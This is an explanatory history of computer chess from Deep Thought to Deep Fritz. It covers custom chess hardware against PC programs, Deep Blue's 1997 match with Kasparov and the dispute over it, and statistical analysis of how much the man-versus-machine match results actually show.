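Deep Thought's result two months later was much stronger. At the Software Toolworks Championship in Long Beach, California, it scored 6½ out of 8 and shared first place with the English grandmaster Tony Miles, ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal. It beat Bent Larsen of Denmark, who became the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a tournament. Its performance rating was 2,745. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* dates HiTech's and Deep Thought's wins over grandmasters to 1989, but detailed chronologies place the Denker match in September 1988 and the Long Beach tournament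 in November of that year.

On 22 October 1989 Kasparov beat Deep Thought in both games of a short match. If Levy's 150-point difference between the US and FIDE scales still applied, Deep Thought's performance rating of 2,745 at Long Beach was equivalent to about 2,595 on FIDE's scale. Kasparov was rated 2,775, and a player rated 180 points lower would be expected to score only about half a point in two games, so Deep Thought did only slightly worse than its Long Beach result predicted.

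Deep Thought's other games that year suggest a slightly lower level. It drew a two-game match with Olivier Renet (2,480), split two games with Robert Byrne (2,465) and beat Miles (2,570). Counting the two losses to Kasparov, it scored three points from seven games against opponents with an average rating of 2,573, a performance rating of about 2,520. At the first Harvard Cup, an event between grandmasters and programs, it scored one point out of four. By the end of 1989 it was probably close to the ordinary grandmaster standard of 2,500, and well below the world champion.

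### Why the firsts came years apart

| Kind of first | Against masters, or at master level | Against grandmasters, or at grandmaster level |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz game | By August 1978 (Levy) | By 1979 |
| Single game in a match or tournament | September 1978 (Levy) | September 1988 (Denker) |
| Tournament result | 1981 (Cray Blitz) | November 1988 (Deep Thought) |
| Rating over many games | 1983 (Belle) | Unsettled at the end of 1989 |

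If blitz games count, the first win over a grandmaster came about nine years earlier. Even in slow games, the first win over a master was likely to come well before programs played as well as masters, because programs kept playing and historians recorded the first success. A player rated 300 points below the opponent has an expected score of 15%, which, if there were no draws, would mean about an 80% chance of winning at least one game out of ten.

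The matches against Levy make computers' progress look later than it was. In May 1988 Deep Thought had a performance rating of 2,571 at a masters' tournament, already above Levy's level at his best, but it did not play him until December 1989. Levy and the magazine *Omni* offered a $5,000 prize for beating him, and he recalled no serious challengers before the Deep Thought team. He was also unusually good at playing against computers. The Spectator (1989) printed the view that a stronger player with less experience of computers might be tempted into tactics and lose where Levy would win. By the time of the match, he had not competed seriously for more than ten years, and Deep Thought's operator told him that the team had just added 30 new terms to its evaluation function, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Levy correctly predicted that he would lose 4–0.

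A tournament result depends on the strength of the field. A program first won a tournament in 1976, scoring 5–0 in Class B, when no program had yet beaten a master in a slow game. The field at Long Beach was far stronger, but Deep Thought played only eight games there, and its 1989 results were about 75 points lower on the same rating scale.

Ratings over many games are the steadiest measure of strength, but they lag when a program improves quickly. Chess 4.5 was still rated 1,722 when it performed at 1,950, because the rating reflected earlier, weaker play. People's ratings lag too, but people seldom improve as suddenly as a program can with a new version or a faster computer.

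## Did the strongest play need specially built machines?

Between 1980 and 1997 the strongest chess computer was usually one with custom hardware, meaning circuits built only to generate, evaluate or search chess positions. Belle, HiTech and Deep Thought, which set many of the computer records of the 1980s, all used such hardware. Other programmers wrote for computers that anyone could buy, from Cray supercomputers to chess sets with a cheap processor. Their programs reached the same level as the custom machines some years later, and the delay shrank over time.

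### What the circuits did

A program on an ordinary processor looks for moves one piece at a time, following each line the piece can travel along and checking what stands on each square. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built a circuit for Belle that does this for the whole board at once. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains the method, which he later refined for his own machines. The circuit has 64 cells, one for each square, and each stores the piece on its square. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sends signals along the lines it attacks, and empty squares pass on the signals of bishops, rooks and queens. The circuit picks the most valuable enemy piece that receives a signal. That piece's square then sends signals back in every direction from which something could attack it, and the circuit picks the least valuable attacker.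 If a pawn and a rook both attack a queen, the circuit first produces pawn takes queen, which is also a good move for alpha-beta to try first. The machine then masks that move and repeats the process to get the next.

Belle's other two hardware parts were a board evaluator and a transposition table, according to Marsh's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. Condon designed the hardware and Thompson wrote the programs.

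Feng-hsiung Hsu found at Carnegie Mellon that speeding up move generation alone gains less than one might expect. In 1985 he fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip, where HiTech used 64. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues report in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that the chip could process two million moves a second. But when Thomas Anantharaman connected it to his chess program, the program searched only 50,000 positions a second, because a workstation still did everything else in software. So Hsu moved part of the search into hardware as well. The workstation searched the first few plies, and the new circuits searched the later ones, which contain most of the positions. To be ready for a tournament seven weeks away, he left castling and repeated positions out of the circuits and let the workstation handle them in its part of the tree. By 1987 this machine,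 ChipTest, searched 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second.

Deep Thought added more hardware for evaluation. It had separate circuits to score piece placement, pawn structure, pawns with a clear run to promotion, and the arrangement of rooks and pawns on each file.

The table sets these machines beside two programs that ran on ordinary computers.

| Machine or program | Year | Positions per second | Cost | Team |
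|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1980 | 160,000 | $17,000 | 2 |
| HiTech | 1985 | 120,000 to 175,000 | Paid for by a US defence research agency | At least 6 |
| Cray Blitz | 1986 | 100,000 | $10 million for the computer | 3 |
| ChipTest | 1987 | 400,000 to 500,000 | $500 to $1,000 in parts | 4 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 750,000 | About $5,000 in seed money | 4 |
| Chess Genius 2 | 1994 | 100,000 | £89, plus a PC | 1 |

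Belle's figures and the price of the Cray come from the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Sources differ on HiTech's speed. Hans Berliner, who led the project, put it at 175,000 positions a second in a 1987 statement quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, while Hsu's team and a 1995 description in ICGA's *Hitech* gave 120,000.

The low prices leave out most of what the machines cost. ChipTest's builders were graduate students who scrounged parts from other projects, and a defence research programme paid to have their chips made. None of the totals includes the designers' time.

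### Supercomputers and home computers

In the early and middle 1980s, strong chess cost more on a general-purpose computer than on a specially built machine. Belle, which was built for chess, beat Cray Blitz at the 1982 North American championship on hardware that cost about one six-hundredth as much. But the best program did not always need custom circuits. Cray Blitz ran on a general-purpose computer and won the world computer championship in 1983. *A Short History of Computer Chess* (Marsland, 1990) describes how it kept the title in 1986 by beating HiTech from a worse position and finishing in a four-way tie. Cray Blitz had at first searched only selected moves. Moving to a faster computer let its programmers search every move and keep the slow, detailed evaluation they had already written.

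Home chess computers were sold commercially by the end of the 1970s. A newspaper clipping on Schaakcomputers.nl describes a firm whose electronic games sold in nearly 1,500 shops. Dan and Kathe Spracklen wrote chess programs for the firm, and their own $5,000 home computer had beaten a program on a million-dollar mainframe. Home chess computers had slow processors, so their programmers had good reason to search fewer positions and judge each one more carefully. Julio Kaplan, a programmer and former world junior champion, argued for this approach in Antic (1985), with more special knowledge applied at each position.

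Commercial programmers could also spend years on a single program. Richard Lang in England wrote the programs for the Mephisto chess computers and later Chess Genius, and Ed Schröder in the Netherlands wrote Rebel. Lang took up chess programming as a hobby in 1981 and later worked on it full time, and his programs held the world microcomputer title in nine of the ten years from 1984 to 1993, according to ICGA's *Chess Genius*.

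Deep Thought's designers conceded that the best commercial machines evaluated positions better than theirs did. They had tried to catch up by automatically tuning about 120 evaluation weights until the machine's preferences best matched the moves in 900 master games. This made Deep Thought's evaluation about as good as HiTech's or Cray Blitz's, but still not as good as that of the best commercial machines. The designers attributed the remaining gap to the many years of human work behind the commercial programs.

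### Upsets by small computers

Rebel would have won the 1986 world championship outright, ahead of supercomputers and custom machines, if it had won its last game, in which it had the advantage. In November 1989 a Mephisto beat Deep Thought at the North American championship. In a newsgroup exchange, Hsu called it a difficult positional game (Hsu and Cracraft, 1990). Mephisto was far slower than Deep Thought, so its better evaluation of quiet positions probably helped.

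Kasparov first struggled against PCs in 1994. In May the program Fritz 3 tied with him for first place in a blitz tournament in Munich, although he won the play-off 4–1. It ran on a 90 MHz Pentium, one of only three PCs that fast in Europe, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In August Chess Genius, on the same kind of processor, knocked him out of the Intel Grand Prix in London, where each side had 25 minutes per game. The Independent's *Champion checked by silicon genius* reports that the program won the first game with eight minutes to spare and drew the second.

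The Spectator warned against reading much into the result, because the games were fast and Kasparov was visibly nervous. Chess Genius then eliminated the grandmaster Predrag Nikolic but lost easily to Viswanathan Anand, who exploited flaws in its play. Kasparov won a two-game return match in Cologne in 1995 by 1½–½, although the program's new processor was about a third faster. These results put a PC program among strong grandmasters at rapid chess, a much lower standard than matching the world champion in slow games.

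Still, the program did this at 100,000 positions a second on a PC, according to The Independent's *How Kasparov beat a Genius*. Belle was faster in 1980 but played at the level of an ordinary master. One program may do much more work on each position than another, so their speeds are not quite comparable, but better programming must account for much of the difference in strength.

In May 1995 Fritz, running on a Pentium PC, won the world computer championship in Shatin, Hong Kong. In the last round it beat the favourite, the Deep Blue Prototype. The prototype, also called Deep Thought 2, had been developed by Hsu and two colleagues at IBM. It scored 3½ out of 5 in Regan's table of results, and Chess Genius and HiTech each scored 3.

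One game is weak evidence that Fritz was the stronger player. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) puts Deep Thought 2's speed at 3 to 5 million positions a second, 30 to 50 times that of Chess Genius in London, and estimates that a sixfold increase in speed had added about 200 rating points. If its evaluation was equally good, the prototype would therefore have been about 400 points stronger than a PC program, with an expected score of 91%. An upset would then be unlikely in any one game but not surprising over a whole tournament. The prototype's evaluation was probably worse, which would make the true gap smaller.

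### How many years behind?

A simple measure of the delay is the time between a custom machine reaching a given level of play and programs on ordinary small computers reaching it.

PC programs of the late 1980s were perhaps six or seven years behind the best custom machine, give or take about two years. Belle earned its master rating in 1983. In May 1990 Thompson observed, in a preface to the book that contains Marsland's history, that shop-bought machines were now playing at master level. They may have reached it earlier, so the delay was at most seven years. Deep Thought reached grandmaster level in 1988, and Chess Genius was beating grandmasters at rapid chess six years later. PC programs probably took longer to reach that level in slow games. In the late 1990s Anand lost 4½–1½ to one in blitz and other fast games but beat it 1½–½ in slow ones.

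Early in 1997, Hsu's team tested a single Deep Blue chip against two leading commercial programs running on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. A hardware fault had slowed the chip to roughly the speed of the fastest commercial program, yet it won all ten games. In 40 games, some with several chips, the IBM side scored 95%, which Hsu converts to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. But he says the figure has no bearing on real playing strength, because the chips kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in their opponents.

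The 10–0 score at equal speed suggests that custom hardware had gained an advantage besides speed. In software, each extra term in the evaluation function slows the search. Circuits can compute many terms in parallel, so the designers of Deep Blue could add thousands of them with little loss of speed. Hsu estimated that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what his chip did for one position.

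Commercial programs caught up soon afterwards. Vladimir Kramnik recalls in a foreword published by Chess Tigers that he prepared for a match planned for 2001 by going through Deep Blue's 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop. He was shocked to find Fritz "simply playing better". This comparison favours Fritz because it relied on Fritz's own evaluations. Regan made a more neutral comparison by rating players on how closely their moves matched those chosen by a later engine, Rybka 3. His ratings are 2,850 for Deep Blue in 1997, 2,845 for the commercial program Deep Junior in 2000 and 3,055 for Deep Fritz in 2002. The margins of error are 140 to 190 points, so the order is uncertain, but both Kramnik's account and Regan's figures are consistent with commercial programs catching up in three to five years.

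### Why custom machines faded

Custom chips took longer to design as they became more complex. Hsu's first move generator took six months to design and four more to manufacture. The Deep Blue chip, which also held the evaluation function and search control, took more than three years. The first copies arrived in September 1995 but had faults. Corrected ones arrived in January 1996, a month before Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov. Meanwhile, ordinary processors kept improving without any work by chess programmers. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power a chess team could buy for a given sum grew by about 48% a year, or 3.2-fold in three years.

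A finished chip was also hard to correct. Deep Thought 2's circuits could not recognise endgames in which each side has one bishop and the two stand on squares of opposite colours. Such endgames are often drawn. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how a software patch filled the gap but slowed the machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. A PC programmer could add the same rule in an afternoon and test it overnight on a spare computer. The full-size Deep Blue of 1996 played only six games under tournament conditions, all in its match against Kasparov.

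Later, ordinary processors acquired some of the parallelism that had made Belle fast. A chessboard has 64 squares, so a 64-bit processor can hold a yes-or-no fact about every square, such as whether a white pawn stands there, in a single number called a bitboard. One instruction then acts on the whole board. In Regan's example, a program updates a rook's available moves in two machine cycles. Programmers had discussed the idea since the late 1950s, but 64-bit processors became common in PCs only after 2003. Bitboards therefore had little to do with the upsets of 1994 and 1995, but they help explain why custom hardware did not return. Robert Hyatt turned Cray Blitz into Crafty, a free program that runs on ordinary computers.

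Custom chips had not reached a physical limit. In 1999 Hsu calculated that a new chip made with a newer manufacturing process could search 30 million positions a second, over ten times as many as each chip in Deep Blue. He was forming a company to sell such a chip for desktop computers and thought it might beat the world champion as early as 2000. By 2001 he was working for Compaq.

Hydra, the last custom machine among the leaders, avoided part of the problem by using field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. It decisively beat the grandmaster Michael Adams in a match in 2005. But at two contests between humans and computers in Bilbao, Fritz matched Hydra's score of 3½ out of 4 in 2004, and Junior matched its 3 out of 4 in 2005. By then a custom machine had at best a small lead over programs on sale to the public.

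Thompson and colleagues infer that spending on hardware for top-level computer chess followed the same course, peaking in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then falling. They estimated many of the costs because no published index of computer prices fitted the chess systems whose prices they knew. The peak also depends heavily on Deep Blue, which combined custom chips with an IBM supercomputer. The later fall is still striking, because the programs kept getting stronger. In the board game Go, the other field for which they could estimate costs, spending reached a new peak in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

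## What did Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov establish?

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York. It was the first machine to win a match against a reigning world champion at tournament time limits, and 1997 is now usually given as the year machines overtook people at chess. But the match lasted only six games, and Deep Blue never competed again.

### How the machine searched

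Hsu says the 1997 machine had 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Some accounts from the time of the match give 32 processors and 512 chips. The processors were ordinary ones from IBM workstations, linked by a fast network.

In their technical paper on Deep Blue, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe a search in three layers. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. Those searched a few plies more and passed the positions they reached to the chess chips. The chips searched the last four or five plies, ran a quiescence search and evaluated the result.

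The chips were very fast but could do only a simple search to a fixed depth. The slower software could search selected lines more deeply. For example, when one move was clearly better than every alternative, the line earned credit towards an extra ply, because a player with only one good move is easy to predict. In a three-minute search, Deep Blue examined every line to about 12 plies on average and followed some forced lines to 40 or more.

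IBM's figure of 200 million positions per second was typical of quiet positions. The paper gives an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the match. Cape Argus (2024) mentions speeds of up to 1 billion, which is roughly what 480 chips could reach if none were idle. In practice many chips were idle, because alpha-beta pruning uses the result of one branch to decide how much of the next to search, which makes the work hard to divide among them.

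The evaluation function recognised more than 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. This was backed by a database of 700,000 games, which the machine used to give a bonus to moves that strong players had often played successfully. It also had tables of exact results for every endgame with five or fewer pieces.

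### The first match and the upgrade

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, becoming the first world champion to lose to a computer under tournament conditions. He then studied the program's weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. By the end, most observers thought his lead would have grown in a longer match.

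IBM's team redesigned the chip, added evaluation features and doubled the machine's speed. The team had earlier estimated that a sixfold increase in speed was worth 200 rating points, and by that estimate doubling it would add nearly 80. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought the biggest gains came from the evaluation function. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked on it full-time since August 1996, and other grandmasters had played test games. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program that taught itself to play, had helped tune the function's weights.

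Most experts still expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. His rating had reached 2,820, a new high, and he had just won a strong tournament at Linares in Spain.

### Six games in New York

| Game | White | Result | Moves | Match score (Deep Blue first) | Chance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 45 | 0–1 | Deep Blue, a draw |
| 2, 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 45 | 1–1 | Kasparov, probably a draw |
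| 3, 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 48 | 1½–1½ | Kasparov, possibly a win |
| 4, 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 | 2–2 | Kasparov, a win |
| 5, 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 49 | 2½–2½ | Kasparov, probably a win |
| 6, 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 19 | 3½–2½ | None reported |

In game 1 Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his advancing pawns won the endgame. Later analysis found that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens were traded. Near the end, a bug put the program into a loop, and it escaped by picking a legal move at random. Kasparov did not know about the bug and took the odd move as a sign of deep calculation, though he denies that it unsettled him in the next game.

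In game 2 Kasparov chose a closed position because programs usually handled those badly. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces until they had almost no useful moves. On move 45 it attacked his queen with a rook. Exchanging queens would have lost the game, so he resigned.

Within hours, chess players on the internet had found that Kasparov could have drawn. He could have moved his queen to e3, deep in White's position, and let White take a bishop. His rook would then have joined the attack, and his queen would either have won the bishop back or kept checking the white king forever, which is a draw. His assistants told him at lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine. He thought for five minutes and agreed. According to Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, the Deep Blue team then gave the machine the queen move, and after several minutes it also scored the move as a draw.

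Deep Blue had also made a mistake, on move 45. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) prints its log for that move, which shows a 12-ply search that put White 1.62 pawns ahead, with an exchange of queens in the predicted line. The main drawing line runs for 14 plies before any position repeats, two more than Deep Blue had searched. The engine Komodo 8, from 2014, lowered its estimate of White's advantage from about two pawns to 0.4 within a few seconds.

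Some players have since questioned whether the position was a draw. In one line, White gives a check before Black's checks can begin and seems to keep an attack. MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, followed that line with the engine Stockfish 8 and found that Black can still draw. Another contributor to the same forum discussion claimed a win for White, and a third reported that Kasparov's 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*, calls the position lost. The position has too many pieces to have been solved exactly, but most of the engine analysis points to a draw.

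Kasparov came close to winning each of the next three games. In game 3 he built a dominating position, then gave up a pawn and never had serious winning chances again. In game 4, short of time, he simplified to an endgame that looked winning but missed at least one win. In game 5 he had a pawn about to become a queen. Deep Blue left the pawn alone and moved its king and other pieces to where its rook could give perpetual check. Silver (2015), in a later part of the same review, reports that Kasparov missed a win.

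Game 6 was effectively over by move 8. Kasparov played the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely used, and on move 7 he pushed a pawn to h6 to attack a white knight. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight for a pawn. Kasparov's king could no longer castle to safety and was stuck in the centre, blocking his own pieces. He had to give up his queen for a rook and a bishop, and resigned after 19 moves and less than an hour's play.

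The Independent called the pawn move a known trap and said that Kasparov had forgotten to move his bishop first. Schaeffer and Plaat also thought that he had mixed up his move order, citing the horror on his face. But according to Cape Argus, Hsu wrote in *Behind Deep Blue* that Kasparov had prepared the move. Kasparov has since confirmed this, as quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He knew that the sacrifice was strong but believed that no machine would give up a knight for a pawn without seeing a concrete gain, so he expected the knight to retreat. It is more likely that he planned the move, because accounts from both sides agree that he did, and his horror could just as well have been surprise at the reply.

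In game 6, Deep Blue took the pawn immediately, and Kasparov concluded that the grandmasters on the team had put the move in its opening book. If he was right, the decisive move of the match came from human preparation. This was fair, since human players also memorise openings, but it makes the game poor evidence of how well the machine played on its own.

### Kasparov's complaints and IBM's answers

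After game 3, Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue in game 2. He was suspicious of its 37th move. Deep Blue could have won material by moving its queen to b6, but it first moved its bishop to e4, which left Kasparov no counterplay. In ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan calls this "an incredibly refined move". Kasparov could not understand how a machine that found it could miss an easy draw eight moves later. IBM denied the charge and said its staff had changed the program only between games, which the rules allowed.

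Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, attributed the contrast to search depth. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its usual allowance. It had first preferred the queen move, but deeper search lowered that move's score because Black got too much in return for the material. Deep Blue could search deep enough to find this, but the perpetual check was a few plies too deep. Dann Corbit, a contributor to the TalkChess forum, later ran a long engine search on the same position, and it also chose the bishop move. That search covered about 28 billion positions, which Deep Blue could search in about four minutes.

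Kasparov had asked for printouts of the machine's calculations. IBM refused during the match and, according to Silver, published the full logs in 2000. They look like the output of a search. On move 26 of game 2, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to f4, opening a second front, a move that also struck observers as very human. The log Silver prints shows that the search ranked a bishop move first at ten plies, which is also Komodo 8's choice, then returned to the pawn push at 11 plies by a margin of three hundredths of a pawn. This contradicts Silver's own claim that the machine never looked at another move. A grandmaster giving secret advice would hardly leave such a trace. Because IBM had sole control of the logs for three years, the logs can't completely rule out tampering, but there is no positive evidence of human help.

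Kasparov's other complaints were stronger. IBM refused to show him Deep Blue's practice games, while its team could study all of his published games. He prepared by studying commercial programs and planned to play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. By his own account, this worked perfectly in game 1 but never again. IBM was the opponent, the sponsor and the organiser, so it was paying everyone who was supposed to be neutral. Schaeffer and Plaat conceded this point but noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his.

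Kasparov then challenged IBM to ten more games under an independent organiser, and asked for logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. IBM declined and retired the machine. The company estimated that the match had brought it $500 million of free publicity.

### What six games can show

Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating difference that corresponds to a score. For 3½ points against 2½ it is

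d = 400 × log₁₀(3.5 / 2.5) ≈ 58 points

in Deep Blue's favour. The same calculation for 1996 gives 120 points in Kasparov's favour.

Deep Blue's results were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1, an average of 0.583 points per game, which corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's. The uncertainty is much larger than that lead. The results have a standard deviation of 0.38, and dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of about 0.15. The usual 95% range for Deep Blue's true average is therefore about 0.28 to 0.88, which corresponds to a rating between about 160 points below Kasparov's and 350 above it. A method better suited to so few games would give an even wider range.

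If Deep Blue and Kasparov had been exactly equal, and half their games were draws, as in this match, Deep Blue would have had a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ points in six games. Under these assumptions, each game is like two tosses of a fair coin, with half a point for each head, so 3½ points requires at least seven heads in 12 tosses. With a similar share of draws, a machine 100 rating points weaker than Kasparov would still score 3½ or more about one time in ten.

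The result of a single game also changes the answer a great deal. If Kasparov had drawn game 2, the match would have ended 3–3 and the implied difference would be zero. If Deep Blue had also found its draw in game 1, it would again have won 3½–2½. The calculation treats the games as independent, but Kasparov wrote that game 2 had hurt his concentration for the rest of the match.

According to Regan, the US Chess Federation calls any rating from 25 or fewer games provisional. Showing with 95% confidence that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov would have taken nearly 80 games at the match's scoring rate. Even the ten games he proposed would have left a margin of error of more than 160 rating points either way.

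A machine beat the world champion in a match. Kasparov's complaints about access and organisation are reasons to think he might have done better under other conditions, but he agreed to those he played under. Nothing that came out later justifies overturning the result.

It is still unclear whether Deep Blue was the stronger player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. Kramnik, in the foreword published by Chess Tigers, is "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was still much stronger and had lost his nerve. Regan's rating of the moves favours Deep Blue, but the margins of error are wide enough to reverse the order. The score also slightly favours Deep Blue, but Kasparov lacked information about his opponent. Grandmasters normally prepare for each other from published games, and in 1996 he had played better as he learned the program's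 habits. The two were probably close in strength in May 1997, and the match can't show which was ahead.

The match established even less about machines in general. Deep Blue was one specially built computer, and commercial programs were well behind it. The grandmaster John Nunn tried several home programs on the position before the pawn push in game 2, and none found the move at tournament speed. Deep Blue also hadn't qualified for the match by beating other leading grandmasters. Schaeffer and Plaat suspected that the positional style of Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's great rival, might have given it trouble, but IBM retired the machine before anyone could test this.

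## When did computers become clearly stronger than the best humans?

Computers were beating top players in fast games by 1998. In slow games, they matched the best humans in 2002 and 2003 and surpassed them between 2004 and 2006. IBM had retired Deep Blue, so most of the evidence comes from commercial programs.

The table gives the program's score first, and "slow" again means tournament time limits.

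| Date | Program and hardware | Opponent | Time control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Rebel 10 on a 450 MHz PC | Viswanathan Anand | Four blitz, two 15-minute and two slow games | 5–3 |
| July 2000 | Deep Junior | Nine grandmasters at Dortmund | Slow | 4½–4½ |
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | Slow | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior, 3 million positions a second | Garry Kasparov | Slow | 3–3 |
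| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | Slow | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Hydra, Deep Junior on four processors, Fritz 8 on a laptop | Three grandmasters at Bilbao | Slow | 8½–3½ |
| June 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | Slow | 5½–½ |
| November 2005 | Hydra, Junior, Fritz | Three former FIDE champions at Bilbao | Slow | 8–4 |
| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz 10 on two 3 GHz Xeon chips | Kramnik | 40 moves in two hours, then 16 an hour | 4–2 |

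### Level scores from 1998 to 2003

Anand was second in the world rankings when he played Rebel on the Italian island of Ischia. Rebel (1998) put the program's speed at about 200,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Deep Blue's. The program won the blitz games 3–1 and the 15-minute games 1½–½. Anand then drew the first slow game and won the second, according to Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998). In that game Rebel had four connected pawns with no enemy pawns in their way. Its evaluation function gave them a high value, but Anand could easily stop them. Rebel's programmer, Ed Schröder, told Aaron in *REBEL Not To Play Other Computers* that every program would have lost that game.

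Two slow games are weak evidence of strength, and Dortmund was a better test. Deep Junior's nine opponents there had an average rating of 2,702, so its even score gives a performance rating of about 2,700. It beat Robert Hübner and Peter Leko and lost to Kramnik and Jeroen Piket. Results elsewhere in 2000 were lower. Four programs played in the Israeli League. According to Rebel, its own program did best, scoring 5½ out of 8 for a performance rating of 2,541.

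Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, led Deep Fritz 2½–½ after three games in Bahrain. He blundered badly in game 5. In game 6 he gave up a piece for an attack, which is risky against a program that defends accurately, and resigned when the attack failed. Later analysis suggests that the final position was a draw, so by resigning he probably gave up the half point he needed to win the match.

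Kasparov's two matches in 2003 were just as close. In the last game against Deep Junior, he reached a decent position but offered a draw because, he said, he feared making a blunder. Against X3D Fritz, which he played on a virtual board through 3D glasses, he lost the second game because of a single mistake. Regan rates the program's moves above the human's in all three drawn matches, but the margins of error overlap each time. In the Deep Junior match, for example, the ratings are 2,855 for the program and 2,750 for Kasparov.

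### Bilbao and Hydra

The humans won only one of the 12 games at Bilbao in 2004, when Sergey Karjakin, the lowest-rated of the three human players, beat Deep Junior. Fritz scored 3½ out of 4 running on a laptop that the grandmaster John Nunn described as "from the local department store" (quoted in ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005). The humans again won one game in 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz on 21 November. That is the last known win by a human against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

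Between the two Bilbao events, Hydra beat Adams, the world number seven, 5½–½ in London. Adams drew the second game from an essentially lost position and lost the other five. If the two had been equally strong, with a 50% chance of a draw in each game, Hydra would have had a 0.3% chance of scoring 5½ or more out of six. The match is weaker evidence that Hydra was better than Kasparov, because a machine playing exactly at Kasparov's peak rating of 2,851 would have had about a 4% chance of scoring so well against Adams, who was rated 2,741. The statistician Jeff Sonas, whose method allows for the small number of games, put Hydra's performance rating at about 2,850, while the ordinary formula gives nearly 3,160.

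The chess writer Mig Greengard observed in the same report that programs had usually beaten grandmasters by punishing a blunder, whereas Hydra beat Adams without needing one. He cautioned that even Hydra's play was far from perfect, since people using laptops had recently beaten it in a tournament that allowed computer help.

### Kramnik overlooks mate in one

Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in Bonn by 4–2, drawing four games and winning none. The match is best known for the end of game 2, described in ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006). Kramnik had Black and played from preparation, hardly stopping to think before move 17. He reached a promising endgame, with two pawns against one on the queen's side. On move 33 he took a rook, apparently expecting an easy win, but moving his own rook to safety would have kept his advantage. Fritz took Kramnik's rook with a knight, which now guarded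 h7, next to Kramnik's king.

Kramnik could still force a draw by moving his king. Instead he moved his queen to e3, stood up and picked up his cup. Fritz moved its queen to h7, where its knight protected it, and checkmated him. Kramnik had half an hour left on his clock. At least one commentator had missed the threat too, and Fritz's operator kept looking back at the screen to check that he had entered the move correctly.

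The match result may well have depended on Kramnik's blunder in game 2. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, Fritz would still have won 3½–2½. But Kramnik chose the sharp Sicilian Defence in game 6 because he was a point behind and needed a win. At 2½–2½, he could have played safely for a draw and a tied match. Several commentators also thought he had missed a win in game 1. Fritz's win in game 6 doesn't look like an accident, though. According to ChessBase, Fritz brought out its rook with a manoeuvre that nobody had tried in that position and made several retreats that amused the commentators until they saw the point. It then won a pawn and the endgame.

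How often a player blunders is part of that player's strength. Ratings count games lost to blunders like any others, and avoiding them is one of a program's main advantages. Still, even the actual score is weak evidence on its own, because if the two sides were equally strong and drew half their games, the machine would do at least that well about 19% of the time.

In 2002 and 2003, the programs scored a combined 9 points out of 18 against Kramnik and Kasparov. From 2004 to 2006 they scored 26 out of 36, winning 18 games and losing two. The later score corresponds to a lead of about 166 rating points over their opponents. Counting the game Kramnik lost through a blunder as a draw lowers the lead only to 154.

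Part of the improvement came from weaker opposition. The 2004 Bilbao team had an average rating of 2,681. If the 2005 team was similar, the programs' 36 opponents averaged about 2,700, and the programs performed at about 2,870, just above Kasparov's peak, with a 95% range of about 2,790 to 2,960. The calculation also combines several programs of different strengths, including the Deep Junior that scored only 1½ out of 4 in 2004. By the end of 2006 the best program was probably stronger than any human in slow play, but these games alone don't prove it conclusively.

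### How the rules helped the humans

Top players usually approached programs much as David Levy had in the 1970s, by keeping the position closed and playing for a long-term advantage. Kramnik won his two games in Bahrain with patient play of this kind. Adams did not attempt it systematically. He told Arghandewal (2005), in *'Hydra is the Kasparov of computers'*, that a program on a laptop might make useless moves in a closed position, but that the most powerful machines no longer went badly wrong. He also thought that playing only to spoil the computer's game, as Kasparov had sometimes done against Deep Blue, harmed the human's own play.

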